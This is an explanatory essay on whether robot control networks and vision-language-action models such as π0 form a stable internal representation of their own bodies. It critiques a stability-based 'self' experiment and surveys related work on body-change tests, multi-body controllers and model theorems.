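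The researchers redrew their sample of pairs at random many times to see how reliable these differences were. The freezing result kept its direction in 92.7% of the redrawn samples and the damage result in 91.3%. Both are below the usual 95% threshold.

The definition also nearly guarantees the freezing result. If some neurons barely change when the robot learns a new behaviour, preventing them from changing should make little difference. The damage result is better evidence that the group does something useful, but it doesn't show what. A neuron that registers whether the robot is tipping over would help with walking, turning and hopping, so damaging it would hurt all three even if it contained no information about the legs.

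The researchers use "self" to mean a functional structure in a network, and they do not claim that their robots are conscious. The dispute is over what that structure represents.

### What else stayed the same

The body was constant throughout the experiment, but so were gravity, the flat ground, the friction, the sensors and the order of the 48 input numbers. The researchers fixed the physical settings so that nobody could attribute the stable group to carefully chosen changes in the environment. As a result, the experiment can't separate the body from its surroundings. The stable group could represent the legs, gravity, the format of the inputs, or some mixture of these.

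The robot arm adds to this doubt because a stable group also formed in its network, which had little to do with how the arm is put together. The network received only 12 numbers and put out four. In that benchmark, the four outputs move the hand in three directions and work the gripper, while the simulator controls the joints.

Theory gives the idea some support, though less than it may seem. The Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 is the classic argument that controlling something successfully requires a model of it. But *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that the theorem's notion of a model can be trivial, since on a simple task an agent can succeed by always doing the same thing. Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2025. If an agent can observe its whole environment and does well enough on every goal in a rich family of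 multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how the environment responds to its actions. Nayebi extended this kind of result to agents that see only part of their environment and do well only on average.

The proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose a robot has long legs half the time and short legs the other half, with no sensor to detect which. A step across a gap succeeds 90% of the time with long legs and 10% with short ones, and the robot has to bet on whether it will succeed. If the robot remembers enough of its earlier movements to tell which legs it has, it wins 90% of its bets. Otherwise it has to bet the same way in both cases and wins only 50%. A robot that does nearly as well as possible must therefore retain some information about its legs.

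If the legs are always long, the robot can win 90% of its bets by always betting on success. According to Nayebi, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals". The four-legged robot had to learn the effects of its commands, at least well enough to choose good ones, and those effects depended on its legs. But its training never tested whether it separated the effect of its legs from those of the ground and gravity, so it could have learned only their combined effect.

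### Changing the body instead of the task

A better test would keep the behaviours the same and change the body. The robot could learn to walk, turn and hop as before, then do all three again with one leg 20% longer. If the stable group represents the body, it should change more than the rest of the network, reversing the original result. As a comparison, the researchers could keep the original legs and make the floor more slippery, which should leave a body representation mostly intact. If the group changed about equally in both cases, it would more likely store whatever the phases had in common.

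Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' experiments don't include this test. They used three kinds of robot, but each robot kept the same body throughout, and the six-legged one's network started from scratch. The controls in their supplement, which use a single behaviour, other thresholds or other robots, also keep each robot's body constant.

Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. A network might also respond to a longer leg by changing its activity rather than its weights, as a person does on stilts after some practice. Researchers could test for this by varying the leg length throughout training, trying to predict it from the stable group's activity, and then damaging the group to see whether the robot misplaces its longer leg.

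Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, ran roughly the reverse of the test. They kept the robot the same and changed only the numbers that describe it. For instance, an engineer has to decide whether a knee bent forwards counts as plus or minus 30 degrees. Either choice describes the same knee, as long as the sensor readings and commands use the same convention.

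Three networks each learned to move 100 simulated bodies. Each network received a description of whichever body it was controlling. The table gives the average scores.

| Robot | Score |
|---|---|
| 80 familiar robots, original description | 4,030.6 |
| 98 new robots | 1,489.6 |
| The same 80 familiar robots, equivalent new description | 51.6 |

So the networks performed far better with an unfamiliar body than with a familiar one described by numbers in an unfamiliar format. Reversing the direction of some joints was enough to make performance collapse. Converting the numbers back to the original format restored the original performance exactly, so the networks still had the skill but could use it only with numbers in that format.

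This failure doesn't show that the networks learned nothing about bodies. Malladi and colleagues see no reason to expect a network to handle a convention it has never encountered, and a person whose nerves had been crossed would also fall over. But the result shows how easily a body-change test could mislead. If an experimenter fitted a new leg whose motor measured angles in the opposite direction, the network might fail because of the reversed sign, and the experimenter might blame the leg.

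The same study also supports Nayebi's point that an agent has to represent only what its goals test. When Malladi and colleagues randomly reversed joint directions during training, the share of performance the networks kept after a reversal rose from 3.6% to 80.6%, while performance on the original descriptions fell by about 10%. The descriptions had already included the joint directions, but the networks apparently learned to use them only once they affected performance.

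### Networks that control many bodies

When a network learns to control many bodies, its performance in training depends on identifying which one it has, and researchers have found traces of that information inside such networks. In *PolyMorph* (2026), the internal representations of a single walking controller for many legged robots clustered by number of legs and body structure. The system for four-legged robots in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) has two internal states. One keeps track of which robot it is, while the other drops that information but retains the robot's speed.

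These examples are weaker evidence than they appear that a representation of the body forms without being built in. The second system receives a description of the body at every step, so it would be strange if no trace of it remained. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a network that infers trunk mass and joint properties from movement, but this is another deliberately trained body model, because the network was given the true values during training.

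Information about the body can also fade as a controller computes the robot's next action. *RecMorph* (2026) describes a controller that first processes each limb separately and then passes information between limbs. A simple probe of the controller's internal activity could identify the robot with 84% accuracy before that exchange but only 61% afterwards, while the robot's next action became easier to predict. The controller may need information about which body it has only until it has worked out what that body should do. Looking for a self in the most stable or most readable part of a network could therefore miss body information that the network has already used.

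### What would carry over to vision-language-action models

No published study appears to have applied Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' method to a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) mentions related work that sorts a VLA's internal features into general and memorised ones, but a general feature may have nothing to do with the body.

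The closest experiment is in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), where the VLA π0 learned ten tasks in turn with the same simulated arm. To find out where it lost its earlier skills, the researchers combined parts of the network from before and after it learned a new task. Using the newer vision-language part hurt the earlier task more than using the newer action part did, which suggests that the action part had changed less in ways that affected the earlier task. One would expect the action part to hold information about the arm, which was the same in every task. But the tasks also shared kinds of movement, such as picking things up and putting them down, which could also explain the action part's stability.

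π0 also relearned lost skills quickly. It needed only about 6% to 11% of the original training to recover its best performance on an earlier task, while a small network without prior training often needed more training than it did the first time. A network can therefore retain knowledge of a task even when its performance drops, so a body-change test should measure how fast a VLA relearns as well as how badly it does at first.

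There is some evidence that a VLA's internal states reflect the limits of its body. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the activity that tracks the angle of a wrist forms an open arc instead of a circle, because the wrist can't turn all the way round. Altering this activity makes the robot turn its wrist the other way, as if to correct an error. The model receives the wrist angle as an input, but nobody trained it to represent the joint's limits, and it uses this representation when it moves the wrist.

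Stability across tasks would be a poor guide to such representations, because a VLA starts with much knowledge unrelated to robots. Häon and colleagues found a neuron for Spanish first names in π0. It probably changes little from task to task, and if so, a definition based on stability would favour counting it as part of the robot's self. The quadruped's network started without any such knowledge, so it didn't have this problem.

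Training on many robots causes a different problem. If a VLA learns the same ten tasks on ten different arms, the tasks and the physical world stay constant while the body changes, so the stable part of the network would contain almost everything except the body. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) reports that training one VLA on several robots and tasks together caused no obvious interference, and suggests that what the model learned isn't closely tied to any one body. This fits Kareer and colleagues' finding that π0.5 distinguished less between human and robot hands as its training became more varied.

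Some of these VLAs have parts that are specific to one body, but only because engineers built them in. *DyPES-VLA* (2026), for example, sends each robot's data through an encoder and decoder specific to that robot. A model like the one in *LAP* (2026), which transfers to new robots without such parts, would be a better place to look for a body representation that engineers didn't build in.

The definition could be fixed by requiring that a self-representation stay the same when a robot changes tasks and differ when another body does the same task. Researchers could train copies of one VLA on the same tasks with two arms that look the same except for forearm length. Neurons that were stable across tasks in each copy but differed between the copies would be candidates for a self-representation. A third copy, trained on the first arm in a different random order, would show how much the copies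 differ by chance.
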